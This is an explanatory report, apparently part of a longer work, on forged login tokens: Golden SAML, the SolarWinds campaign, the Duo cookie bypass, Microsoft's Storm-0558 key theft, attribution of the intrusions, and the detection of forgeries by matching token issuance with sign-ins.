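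Evidence from outside the file store can also clear Meyer. Lin notes that an institution that monitors its own network traffic may be able to show that an attack that seemed to come from it did not. Similarly, the company's network records might show that Meyer's laptop was off at 03:12. Such records often last only a few weeks, so investigators should copy them and the identity provider's log before they question Meyer.

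## Golden SAML and the SolarWinds campaign

*Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), a post for the security company CyberArk, named the technique of forging SAML tokens with a stolen signing key, three years before the SolarWinds case made it famous. Reiner describes an intruder who is already inside a company's network and gains control of its identity provider, such as an AD FS server. With a copy of the signing key, the intruder can sign in to every cloud service that trusts that provider, as any user and with any permissions. Some services also accept a user who does not exist.

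The name refers to golden tickets, the forged Windows login tickets described earlier. The security writer Roger Grimes had argued that a golden ticket amounts to forging the server that issues tickets, and Reiner says the same of Golden SAML. An intruder who has copied the key in effect has a second identity provider, which runs on the intruder's computer and keeps no log that the company can read.

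Multifactor login and password resets do not stop this intruder, who never logs in at the company's identity provider. Checking a token's age helps only a little, because an intruder who has the signing key can make a new token. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, for example, rejects a SAML response issued more than five minutes earlier, even if the response specifies a longer validity period.

Reiner called Golden SAML "not a vulnerability per se" because it exploits no error in SAML, AD FS or AWS and works only for someone who has already broken in. The intruder needs to control only the account that AD FS runs under, not the whole Windows network. Reiner advised companies to guard that account closely and replace the signing key periodically, and expected a well-executed forgery to be extremely difficult to detect.

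### From a poisoned update to the mailboxes

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors its customers' networks. Intruders broke into SolarWinds in autumn 2019. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, itself a victim, described what followed at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). In October 2019 the intruders added harmless code to Orion to test whether their changes would reach customers. Between March and June 2020 they put a backdoor, which SolarWinds calls Sunburst, into Orion's updates. They interfered with the build process, the last step in turning source code into a finished program, and left the source code unchanged, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong.

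Sunburst did nothing for 11 days after installation, which made it harder for administrators to connect its first message with the update. It looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. It then contacted the intruders, who chose which customers to pursue. Contacting them required an internet connection, which Orion did not need for its ordinary work. The Internal Revenue Service told Senator Ron Wyden that its Orion server had no such connection, so the backdoor there could not contact the intruders.

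The intruders first sought keys and login credentials in the networks they chose. Sandin and Wise, of the security company Infoblox, describe how the intruders used administrator rights in a victim's Windows network to get the SAML signing certificate and create valid tokens. The intruders then used forged tokens or other credentials to enter Office 365, Microsoft's cloud office service, and read email and documents. Mandia said they targeted particular people and searched for keywords. They also stole tools that FireEye uses to test its clients' defences.

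Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2021), gave figures for each stage in *Strengthening the Nation’s Cybersecurity*, his written testimony for the same hearing. The second row of the table is a White House estimate that Smith passed on.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Customers that received the poisoned update | More than 17,000 |
| US organisations that the intruders pursued further | About 100 companies and 9 federal agencies |
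| Microsoft customers, mostly in the US, that Microsoft told of a break-in | 60 |
| Those among the 60 against which the intruders forged SAML tokens | 15%, or about 9 |

The groups overlap only partly. According to ProPublica, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software. The intruders got into some of those networks by trying common passwords on many accounts, and Smith thought they might have used up to a dozen different methods to get into networks.

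The figure of nine is best read as a minimum. Microsoft could see the intruders only when they moved from a victim's own network into Microsoft's cloud, so its count leaves out cases where they forged tokens for another company's cloud. Microsoft also acknowledged to Wyden that its programs were not designed to detect the theft of the identity tools that grant cloud access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A small share of cases can still include serious damage. Wyden's staff said the US Treasury, one of the victims of forged tokens, lost emails from dozens of officials.

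In the other 85% of cases, the intruders got their credentials in other ways, including by stealing passwords. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' methods, reports that they also used stolen cookies to enter cloud services. So the tokens in most of these cases were probably stolen or wrongly issued. An investigator who looked only for tokens without an issuance record could have missed most of the break-ins that Microsoft knew about.

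### What the victims' logs showed

Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the attack was hard to find because the only sign of it could be "just somebody logging in as one of your employees". An unfamiliar foreign address would normally give such a login away, but the Taipei Times (2020) reported that the intruders worked from servers in the same city as the employee they were impersonating, according to Charles Carmakal, an executive at FireEye's investigations business, Mandiant. The logs recorded the servers' real addresses, but those addresses made the logins look local. Many employees were also working from home in 2020, so logins from unfamiliar local addresses were common.

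The intruders made themselves harder to notice by taking separate credentials for each account they wanted. Mandia compared this with a hotel thief who gets the key to room 404 and then the key to room 407, although the master key is within reach. Someone might have asked why one administrator's account had opened forty mailboxes, but the log looks normal when each mailbox appears to have been opened by its owner. The intruders also limited their activity. At FireEye, they might be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week.

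Some victims' logs contained too little information to reconstruct the intrusion. According to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat, Wyden criticised Microsoft for not supplying federal agencies with more detailed event logging, which would at least have given investigators a better record. After the campaign, Microsoft introduced an efficient way to detect the effects of forged SAML tokens and called its earlier lack of one a "blind spot". ProPublica found that customers could get the new detection only as part of Sentinel, a paid product.

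### The second phone

An alert from an ordinary login system exposed the campaign. In late November 2020, it notified FireEye's security staff that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia explained in written testimony, published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats, that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. The staff still telephoned the employee, Mandia told CBS News, and learned that the second phone wasn't theirs.

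The intruders needed a registered phone to get through FireEye's real login system, which recorded the registration. Forged tokens would have made the phone unnecessary, so if the intruders had relied on them entirely, that alert would not have existed.

FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. The earliest trace they found was on a server running SolarWinds' Orion software, which led them to take the SolarWinds update apart. It contained 18,000 files, of which 3,500 were programs, and staff searched more than a million lines of low-level code before finding the backdoor. Mandia called this "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". FireEye told Microsoft about the break-in just after Thanksgiving and published its findings in December as *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*.

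By then the poisoned updates had been circulating for about nine months. Smith believed that without FireEye's openness the campaign would probably still have been unknown in February 2021. Mandia was less sure, because government officials had not seemed surprised by FireEye's news. He thought they had noticed odd behaviour on some networks without finding its cause.

### A second factor that Duo never checked

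The security company Volexity had already encountered the same intruders, whom it called Dark Halo, at an American think tank. Zetter (2023) writes that Volexity was investigating an unremarkable break-in there in late 2019 when it noticed a second, much more skilled group. This group returned several times a week to copy the email of particular executives, policy specialists and IT staff. Volexity removed the intruders, but they came back twice. Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers’ capabilities include bypassing MFA* reports that they returned first through a weakness in the think tank's Microsoft Exchange email system, and later through Orion.

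Near the end of the second intrusion, the attackers read a user's mailbox through Outlook Web App, which gives browser access to Exchange email. The think tank protected the mailbox with a password and a second check by Duo, a multifactor login provider. The mail server used a cookie called duo-sid to confirm that the user had passed Duo's check.

The mail server had accepted the user's password and a valid duo-sid cookie, but Duo's log showed no attempt to log in to that account. Schneier (2020), in *How the SolarWinds Hackers Bypassed Duo’s Multi-Factor Authentication*, reproduces Volexity's explanation. Volexity ruled out that the intruder had hijacked the real user's session, and a copy of the mail server's memory confirmed that the intruder had presented the cookie. The intruder had obtained a secret key from the mail server and used it to calculate a valid cookie value, which the server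 accepted before opening the mailbox.

This is Golden SAML on a small scale. The intruder used a stolen key to make a credential, and the service accepted it, but the system that should have verified the user had no record of doing so. Comparing the two logs exposed the forgery, and a similar comparison can expose forged SAML tokens. The missing entry in Duo's log was informative because a genuine second check would have left one. In the Entra ID case, by contrast, a missing issuance record was normal.

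The Duo bypass differed from Golden SAML in two ways that matter to a defender. The secret key was on the mail server, so an intruder who controlled that server did not have to break into an identity provider. The forged cookie replaced only the second factor, so the intruder still needed the user's password. Changing that password would have locked the intruder out of the mailbox until the intruder learned the new one.

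Volexity found no flaw in Duo's product. SecurityWeek reported that the attack worked because the think tank had not changed all the secrets connected with its login systems after discovering the earlier breach.

### Attributing the campaign to the SVR

In January 2021 four US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a joint statement that the intruders were "likely Russian in origin". MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* records that in April the US and British governments attributed the intrusions to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Russia denied responsibility.

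Between those two announcements, the company witnesses at the February hearing differed in how firmly they supported the attribution to Russia. Smith told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that there was "substantial evidence" pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointing elsewhere. He was more guarded in his written testimony for the same day, writing that Microsoft could not make a definitive attribution from its own data but did not disagree with the government. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, the security company that SolarWinds had hired to investigate, could not corroborate the Russian link but had no information to suggest it was wrong. Mandia considered Russia the best match.

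The companies relied mostly on evidence of how the intruders behaved, because the intruders had removed many of the usual technical traces. Kurtz said they had cleaned identifying marks from their tools. FireEye found no match for the break-in in 17 years of earlier cases, and neither Microsoft nor the government had seen the attacking network addresses before. FireEye therefore worked partly by elimination. The methods didn't resemble Chinese, North Korean or Iranian espionage, and were most consistent with what FireEye had seen from Russia.

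The intruders' choice of material was more revealing. Their keyword searches suggested that someone had given them a list of things to collect, and Mandia said that when FireEye expelled this group from a company in the past, it came back for the same sort of material. Access records could still show which messages interested the intruders, despite the false names in them.

The intruders' discipline and the scale of the campaign were also treated as evidence of who was behind it. In CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*, Mandia points to the intruders' use of the exact credential for each account and says that no nation other than Russia works like that. Microsoft's engineers estimated from the work involved in each break-in that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had taken part. That estimate is rough, and even if right, it shows only that a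 state was probably behind the campaign, not which one.

This evidence fits Russia well, but it doesn't by itself identify the SVR. A capable rival could imitate some of the behaviour, and elimination works only if the investigators know all the plausible suspects. Mandia told the senators that the government was in the best position to get attribution right. The government's conclusion probably also rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. FireEye kept the intruders under a provisional label until May 2022, when it merged them with APT29, which is also MITRE's name for the group behind the campaign.

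### Who should have warned customers?

Microsoft argues that Golden SAML exploits no fault in its products. Smith told Congress that the campaign had exploited "no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service", and that the intruders forged tokens only after they had gained high-level privileges inside the victim's network. Reiner had made much the same narrow technical point in 2017. Lavi Lazarovitz of CyberArk told ProPublica that when CyberArk described its discovery to a private group of security researchers, including at least one from Microsoft, they asked what the big deal was.

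Andrew Harris, who worked at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020, thought the weakness was very serious. According to a June 2024 ProPublica account, he found it while trying to explain a 2016 break-in at an American technology company, and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that decides which security problems the company needs to address. The centre declined to act. Its staff argued that an intruder would first have to get into a server on the customer's premises, and that this was the "security boundary" that mattered. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time.

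Harris objected that Microsoft was selling its cloud as the safest place for customers' most valuable data. But for any customer that used AD FS, that data was only as safe as the customer's own on-premises AD FS server. Customers had to know about that risk before they could decide whether to accept it.

Harris proposed an interim measure: tell customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, the feature that let employees reach both local and cloud services with one login. By Harris's account, the product manager Mark Morowczynski raised several objections:

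- A public warning would tip off attackers.
- Federal employees would have to log in twice and could no longer use their mandatory smart cards for the cloud.
- The change might hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a very large Pentagon contract, and would cost it an advantage over its competitor Okta.

The smart-card problem was a real drawback of disabling the feature. There was much less reason to worry about tipping off attackers after November 2017, when CyberArk published a description of the technique and a working demonstration. Mandiant researchers presented another demonstration at a conference in Germany in March 2019, after notifying Microsoft. Harris says that Microsoft still refused to change course. He persuaded the New York Police Department to disable the feature, which a senior official there confirmed. After the SolarWinds campaign came to light, Microsoft advised its Microsoft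 365 customers to disable it too.

Much of this account depends on Harris's memory of private conversations, and he now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. But three former colleagues remembered hearing about the dispute at the time, and Microsoft did not contest ProPublica's findings. Microsoft said its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Morowczynski did not return ProPublica's calls.

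Harris's account also conflicts with what Smith told the Senate in 2021. Smith wrote that security staff at Microsoft, in government and across the industry had learned of Golden SAML "at precisely the same time", from the 2017 publication. If Harris is right, Microsoft's response centre had heard about it before then.

While the investigation was still going on, Wyden also asked why Microsoft had not warned the government about a technique it had known of since at least 2017. A Microsoft lobbyist replied in February 2021 that Golden SAML "had never been used in an actual attack" and that the intelligence agencies had not treated it as a priority. Yet the NSA had said publicly two months earlier that intruders had known and used the technique since at least 2017, as the Reuters report on NDTV pointed out. Both statements may have been sincere, since the NSA could have known of attacks that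 Microsoft had not heard about. But Microsoft had weak grounds for saying "never". It had admitted that its programs were not designed to detect the theft of identity tools, so it could easily have missed earlier cases.

At the Senate hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked what Microsoft had done about the problem after learning of it. Smith answered that Microsoft had long been urging customers towards newer login standards, and listed five precautions: move the login system to the cloud, secure every device, use multifactor login, limit each user's privileges and run modern antivirus software. He said an organisation that did all five would in all likelihood have suffered "almost no damage".

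Some of this is sound. A company that moves its login system to the cloud and retires its AD FS server no longer has a signing key on that server for attackers to steal, and tighter privileges make an AD FS server harder to reach. Smith also wrote in his testimony that most of the breached federal agencies Microsoft dealt with lacked basic protections, including multifactor login. But multifactor login can't stop a forged token once attackers have the key, and Sunburst could shut down antivirus products, including Microsoft's own. The list also covered what customers could have done, but not whether Microsoft had given them a clear reason to do it.

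Microsoft is right that an identity provider can't protect its users from someone who has taken control of it. That is true of any federated login system, and no software patch would have removed the risk. But Microsoft could have warned customers that anyone who stole one key could get into all their federated cloud accounts. It could also have advised the most sensitive customers to keep that key in an HSM, and given customers a way to notice forged logins. The critics' case is strongest on the warning, because it would have taken the least effort and Microsoft's staff had the information to give it.

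Wyden was still making that case in July 2023, after the Storm-0558 intrusion. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Dark Reading's *Senator Blasts Microsoft for Negligence in 365 Email Breach*, that Microsoft "never took responsibility for its role in the SolarWinds hacking campaign". ProPublica published its article in June 2024, on the morning Smith was due to answer a House committee's questions about Storm-0558. Several members asked about Harris's warnings, and The Record reported that Smith repeatedly said he had not read the story and could not comment.

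## Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft signing key

Smith appeared before the House committee in June 2024 because of an intrusion a year earlier. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, using tokens it had signed with a stolen Microsoft key. The SolarWinds intruders had needed a separate signing key for each organisation whose tokens they forged, but a fault in Microsoft's software let Storm-0558 use this one key to open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

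The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account. The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and several victims. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. Many of the victims worked on relations with China, and the intrusion came just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. Victims outside the United States included four government bodies and several organisations in Britain. The intruders also entered 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States.

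### An old key and a missing check

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumer accounts, such as those for Outlook.com and Hotmail, and another, now called Entra ID, for businesses and governments. Each has its own signing keys. Replacing these keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen one is useful. According to the Board, Microsoft had automated rotation in the business system. In the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, staff did it by hand and infrequently. Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys after a major cloud outage in 2021 that was linked to manual rotation. It had not yet automated the process and had no alert for keys that were too old.

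Storm-0558 obtained a 2016 signing key that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. The cloud security company Wiz identified the key from archived copies of Microsoft's published list of public keys. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* reports that the matching certificate expired on 4 April 2021. Microsoft's systems no longer signed tokens with the key, but it was still on the list in June 2023, so services kept accepting tokens signed with it.

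This first failure exposed consumer accounts. Business accounts should have remained safe, because a consumer key has no authority over them. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that protection failed. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing consumer and business keys together, for the benefit of programs that serve both kinds of customer. A program that uses the combined list has to make two checks:

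- Does the signature match a key on the list?
- Does that key have authority over the account named in the token?

Microsoft's documentation described the second check, but the software library it gave to developers performed only the first. In 2022 Microsoft's own mail developers switched to the combined list. They assumed the library did both checks, so they did not add the missing one. From then on, Exchange Online would accept a token for a State Department employee that was signed with a key meant for Hotmail users.

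Either failure alone would have done less damage. The Board concludes that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys or had set up an alert for old ones. If the mail developers had added the second check, the intruders could not have entered email accounts at the State Department or any other business customer, though personal accounts would still have been exposed because the key was valid for them.

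Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered that a consumer key could open business mail, but it told the Board that the group might have found out through trial and error. Microsoft suspects that the group stole the key in 2021, a year before Microsoft changed its mail software in a way that let the key open business mailboxes.

### From a forged token to genuine ones

The forged token was only the way in. In a technical analysis published on 14 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) described how the intruders turned it into tokens that Microsoft's own software had issued. In outline:

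1. The intruders wrote a token that named the victim and signed it with the stolen key.
2. Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Exchange email, accepted the token.
3. The intruders asked an interface behind Outlook Web Access for an access token for Exchange Online, and the interface issued one.
4. They used the new token to look through folders and download messages and attachments.
5. To keep their access, they presented that token to the same interface and received another.

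The token in step 1 was forged, and those in steps 3 and 5 were wrongly issued. Golden tickets produce the same combination. Step 5 depended on a separate design flaw in the interface, which should have accepted only tokens from one of Microsoft's two identity systems but also accepted tokens it had issued itself.

Because of that flaw, blocking the stolen key would not necessarily have ended the access. The intruders might have gone on renewing the tokens they already held. Microsoft therefore closed the route in stages:

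| Date in 2023 | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Stopped Outlook Web Access from renewing tokens issued by the interface |
| 27 June | Blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in Outlook Web Access |
| 29 June | Finished replacing the key, and revoked every other consumer signing key then valid |
| 3 July | Blocked use of the key for all affected consumer customers, so that tokens made earlier would fail |

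The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on 26 June. Wiz also found the old key still on Microsoft's published list on 27 June. Microsoft's later dates are therefore more likely to be right. By either account the blocking worked, since the intruders almost immediately began sending phishing messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

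### Big Yellow Taxi

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Exchange Online can log a record called MailItemsAccessed when someone opens mail. The department's security staff had built their own alerts on these records, including a rule they called "Big Yellow Taxi".

The rule drew on three years of experience with unusual access to mailboxes. Staff had listed the applications that used the department's mailboxes and worked out how each normally interacted with Exchange Online. The rule compared new records with that baseline and raised an alert when an application was unfamiliar or behaved differently. The CISA and FBI advisory *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (July 2023) gives the expected application identifier as an example of what such a baseline contains.

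Big Yellow Taxi worked because it checked how someone had reached the mailbox as well as the name in the record. The intruders' route did not match the department's usual traffic.

According to the Board, the department's staff first saw anomalies on Thursday 15 June 2023, and the Big Yellow Taxi rule produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Staff rated the new alerts as only moderately serious, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that Friday. Over the holiday weekend they noticed that the affected employees were all helping to prepare Blinken's trip to Beijing. By 19 June they had confirmed that an intruder had read six accounts, and they later found seven more.

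Few if any of the other victims could have done the same, because Microsoft supplied MailItemsAccessed records only to customers who paid for a higher tier of service. Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for victims once it had identified them, but it had never collected the records of earlier reads. Microsoft first told one of these victims, the Commerce Department, that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, and other logs later showed that they had been reading its mail since 6 June. The Board heard that even among organisations that had the records, few analysed them in detail, because there were so many, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

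CISA concluded that Storm-0558 could not have read the mail without creating MailItemsAccessed records. CISA already had staff at the State Department looking for intruders, and it tested this by repeating the attack. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated tokens through Outlook Web Access and used them to extract email through the same interface as Storm-0558. Investigators later examined Storm-0558's tools and confirmed that CISA had reproduced everything except the forgery. The finding applies only to the method Storm-0558 used, and it doesn't mean that someone will notice the records.

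### Ten days on the wrong theory

Microsoft opened its investigation on 16 June and soon identified Storm-0558 from the group's servers and methods, but it did not recognise the forgery for another ten days. Microsoft says its analysts initially assumed that the group was stealing correctly issued tokens, most probably with malware on customers' devices.

It was reasonable to suspect token theft first. Such theft is common, and Microsoft had seen this group take an interest in stealing and reusing tokens since at least August 2021, but had never seen it forge one. Correctly identifying the group may even have made the mistake more likely, because its history suggested theft.

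Microsoft's initial advice also led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to suspect that the intruders were taking tokens from victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. The NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many devices as it could. The US Commerce Department, acting on the same theory, collected the devices of all its affected users and temporarily suspended their mailboxes. The British search did not find the cause, and no examination of a phone or tablet could have, because the intruders had not needed access to the victims' devices.

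The responders were checking two of the six premises listed earlier, that the tokens had stayed with their owners and that the owners controlled their devices. Both may well have been true. The premises that had failed were that only Microsoft could sign with its key and that its mail service checked tokens properly. Victims could not test either of these, so they depended on Microsoft to consider that its own systems might be at fault.

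Microsoft's analysts first saw that the intruders were using Exchange Online's internal credentials, which the mail service normally derives from a token issued by the business identity system. They then searched Microsoft's logs for the corresponding tokens and, over several days, concluded that there were none. This suggested forgery, so they considered whether someone had stolen a business signing key. When they examined the Exchange activity more closely, they found that the signatures came from a consumer key.

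The Board dates this discovery to 26 June. Microsoft investigated through the night and by the end of the next day was highly confident that the group had forged tokens with a stolen key. It gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in the company's senior leaders and board of directors.

The forgery also made some ordinary advice useless. The first message Congressman Bacon noticed from Microsoft was an email telling him to change his password. He thought it looked like a scam, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. About a month later, the FBI told him that his personal email had been compromised and he had done nothing wrong.

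### Every token signed with the old key was forged

Investigators who discover a stolen signing key usually have to separate forged tokens from large numbers of genuine ones. Both have equally valid signatures because the identity provider has been using the same key to sign tokens for its real users.

Microsoft had stopped signing with the key that Storm-0558 used, so it could infer that any token bearing the key's signature came from the intruders. Microsoft also pointed out that none of its systems ever signed business tokens with a consumer key, whatever the key's age, which was a second reason to attribute business tokens signed with this one to the intruders. Analysts could find the intruders' requests in both the business and consumer systems by searching for the key.

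Legitimate activity could not produce such a signature, so a single match was enough to identify a forged token, whereas most alarms in the earlier worked example were false. The intruders kept trying to use the key after Microsoft blocked it, and these failed attempts helped the company work out which accounts the intruders were targeting.

The search could still miss forged tokens recorded in logs that Microsoft had not kept. The company says the intrusion began on 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because the date rested on logs normally kept for 30 days. The alerts at the State Department came on 16 June, so the oldest of these logs would have dated from around 15 May. Microsoft's date has some independent support, because the first server that the group set up specifically to use its tokens also appeared on 15 May.

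Microsoft's failure to remove an old signing key made the intrusion possible, but Microsoft was fortunate that the key's age also made the intruders' activity unusually easy to pick out. If the group had used a business key in daily use, Exchange Online would have been right to accept the signatures on the forged tokens, and investigators would have had no odd key to search for. They would have had to compare each token with the identity provider's issuance records.

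### How far could the key reach?

Microsoft and Wiz gave very different impressions of how serious the theft was. In its first announcement, on 11 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) said it had seen the group use forged tokens only on Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. It said about 25 organisations were affected, but the Board later put the number at 22. Ten days after the announcement, Wiz argued that the key could have given access to far more than email.

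Wiz examined which Microsoft key lists included the stolen key and which kinds of application relied on those lists. Its analysis covers applications that use version 2.0 of Microsoft's login system. Version 1.0 applications did not trust the key.

| Accounts the application accepts | Could the stolen key open it? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes |
| Personal and business accounts | Yes for personal accounts. For business accounts, only if the application failed to check the key's authority |
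| Business accounts from many organisations | Only if its developers had set it to use the combined key list, which Wiz considers a mistake |
| Business accounts from one organisation | No |

The first two rows cover Microsoft products such as SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, as well as other companies' applications that let people log in with a Microsoft account. Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. Each application's developers had to check the key's authority themselves, and since Microsoft's own mail team had missed this check, other teams probably had too.

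Microsoft described where it had seen the key used, while Wiz described where the key would have worked. The Board accepted both statements. It agreed that the key could have opened other applications, including some belonging to other companies. It also reported that Microsoft was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intruders had used the key only for email.

Microsoft's evidence is strong for its own services, where it could search for the key, but weaker for applications that other companies run. Only an application's own log could reveal a forged token used on it, and Wiz found that most of these logs omit both the token and the key that signed it. If the group had used a forged token on such an application, its owner might have no way to tell. Wiz also warned that intruders who got in before Microsoft revoked the key could have created new credentials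 for themselves, and that an application with an old saved copy of the key list might still accept tokens signed with the stolen key.

Wiz sells cloud security products, so it benefits when customers worry about such risks. But it tested its claims against publicly available key lists and thanked Microsoft for helping to check the technical details. Neither company has reported a case in which Storm-0558 used the key outside email. Microsoft thinks the group kept the intrusion small to avoid detection, which fits the group's choice of victims.

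### Identifying Storm-0558

To work out who the intruders were, investigators relied on the group's servers, tools, habits and choice of targets. The account names in the logs did not help identify them because those names belonged to the victims.

The first lead came from the group's proxies, a network of computers that relayed its traffic and hid where it came from. The group sometimes chose proxies near its targets so that the traffic would look local. Microsoft found that the proxies shared an unusual combination of technical features, which let it recognise new ones as they appeared. Microsoft told the Board that the group had previously used better-hidden networks. Microsoft believed that an earlier disruption had forced the group onto this simpler network, which was easier to identify.

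The group rented one of its servers from an American hosting company. On 21 June, five days after the State Department's alert, the government used a legal order to obtain a copy of the server's disk, which CISA and the FBI analysed separately. The copy showed what the intruders had tried to do and led the State Department to another compromised account. Microsoft also acquired the malware the group used to sign tokens, which helped Microsoft's analysts search for further activity.

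Other clues pointed to China. From April to July 2023 the group worked mainly from Monday to Friday, between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Chinese time. It had previously targeted US and European diplomats and people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs, and this time it targeted officials who dealt with China. Working hours are weak evidence, since several other countries share the time zone and an intruder can keep any schedule. The choice of targets is stronger evidence, because few other governments would have wanted this collection of mail as much.

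In July 2023 Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that Storm-0558 was based in China, but high confidence that it was a distinct group. The Board described it as affiliated with the Chinese government, citing several unnamed sources. The FBI and CISA considered the campaign consistent with the work of a sophisticated state group.

Google's threat researchers linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. They also linked it to the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The Aurora intruders had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies.

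A connection through one entity doesn't prove that the same people carried out all three attacks, but the attackers' aims were strikingly similar. The Board concluded from this that cloud companies had known for more than a decade that a capable group was trying to steal their login keys, and that Microsoft's competitors had done more to prepare. Microsoft renamed Storm-0558 to Antique Typhoon in August 2024.

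### The unexplained theft of the key

How Storm-0558 got the key is still unknown. After discovering the forgeries, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key when it was created to an adversary with a quantum computer powerful enough to work out the private key from the public one. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Work on the last two could make a repeat less likely even if no team ever proved how the key was stolen.

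On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced the end of its technical investigation and published an explanation. It said the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer may save when the program fails so that engineers can find the fault. Six months later Microsoft added a correction at the top of the same page.

| Step in the explanation | September 2023 | March 2024 |
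|---|---|---|
| The key got into a crash dump | A consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and a timing error let the key into the dump | Microsoft had found no dump containing the key, and the timing error had no bearing on whether a dump could contain it |
| The dump left the secure signing environment | Staff moved it to a less protected network, following standard practice | Microsoft's rules had not prohibited such a move, so it could have happened |
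| The intruders copied the key | They probably used an engineer's account that they had taken over, but Microsoft had not kept logs that could confirm it | Still part of the leading hypothesis |

The correction removed most of the evidence for the explanation. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still a broader version of it, in which the key left the signing environment because of some operational error and the group found it through the engineer's account.

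In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. It believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an engineer there, and that the device then joined Microsoft's corporate network. Between April and August 2021 the group captured the engineer's login token and used it to enter the network, where it read documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft later assumed that the group was also reusing stolen tokens against the State Department.

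The 2021 intrusion makes Microsoft's hypothesis plausible, since the group had access and an evident interest in login systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion to the stolen key. It told the Board that it suspected a link because this was the only other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network that it knew of. That argument depends on Microsoft's ability to detect intrusions, and the company had failed to detect the theft of the key.

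Microsoft realised soon after publishing its explanation that parts were wrong, and admitted this to the Board in November 2023. It did not correct the page until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly about its plans. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed the explanation would think that Microsoft had found the flaw and fixed it. Outside researchers had doubted the explanation from the start. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft for publishing its findings but said the account raised "as many questions as it answers".

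Nothing Microsoft has published since then establishes how the group obtained the key. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2024, Congressman Bennie Thompson said this was still unknown, and Smith accepted responsibility for every finding in the Board's report. Ten months later, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the company had moved its signing keys into HSMs and automated their rotation. Microsoft said these and later changes helped block the methods "that we suspect the actor used". The web summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) covers further work on protecting keys but doesn't mention the theft.

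Microsoft does not know how the group obtained the key, so it cannot be sure that the group took nothing else. The Board considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys. Microsoft saw no sign that the group had used any others, but an unused key leaves no forged tokens to find. Microsoft revoked all the consumer keys that were valid in June 2023 and also replaced business keys, which made any other keys the group might have held far less useful.

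## Finding forged tokens by matching issue to use

When an intruder signs in with a token forged with a stolen key, the service records the sign-in, but the identity provider has no record of issuing the token. Investigators can therefore search for sign-ins with no matching issuance record.

Investigators can run this search without a lucky clue like the retired key in the Storm-0558 case. Volexity used the same idea when it compared a mail server's records with Duo's log. After the SolarWinds campaign, Sygnia's *Detection And Hunting Of Golden SAML Attack* detailed the method for AD FS, Microsoft's identity provider software.

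Responders still look for forged tokens by matching issue to use. In July 2026 Microsoft released an update for a flaw that attackers had already exploited in the permissions protecting AD FS signing keys. Three days later, 1898 & Co.'s *Threat Hunt Plan* (2026) advised companies to compare at least 180 days of sign-ins with AD FS's issuance records and to treat any sign-in without a matching record as a possible forgery.

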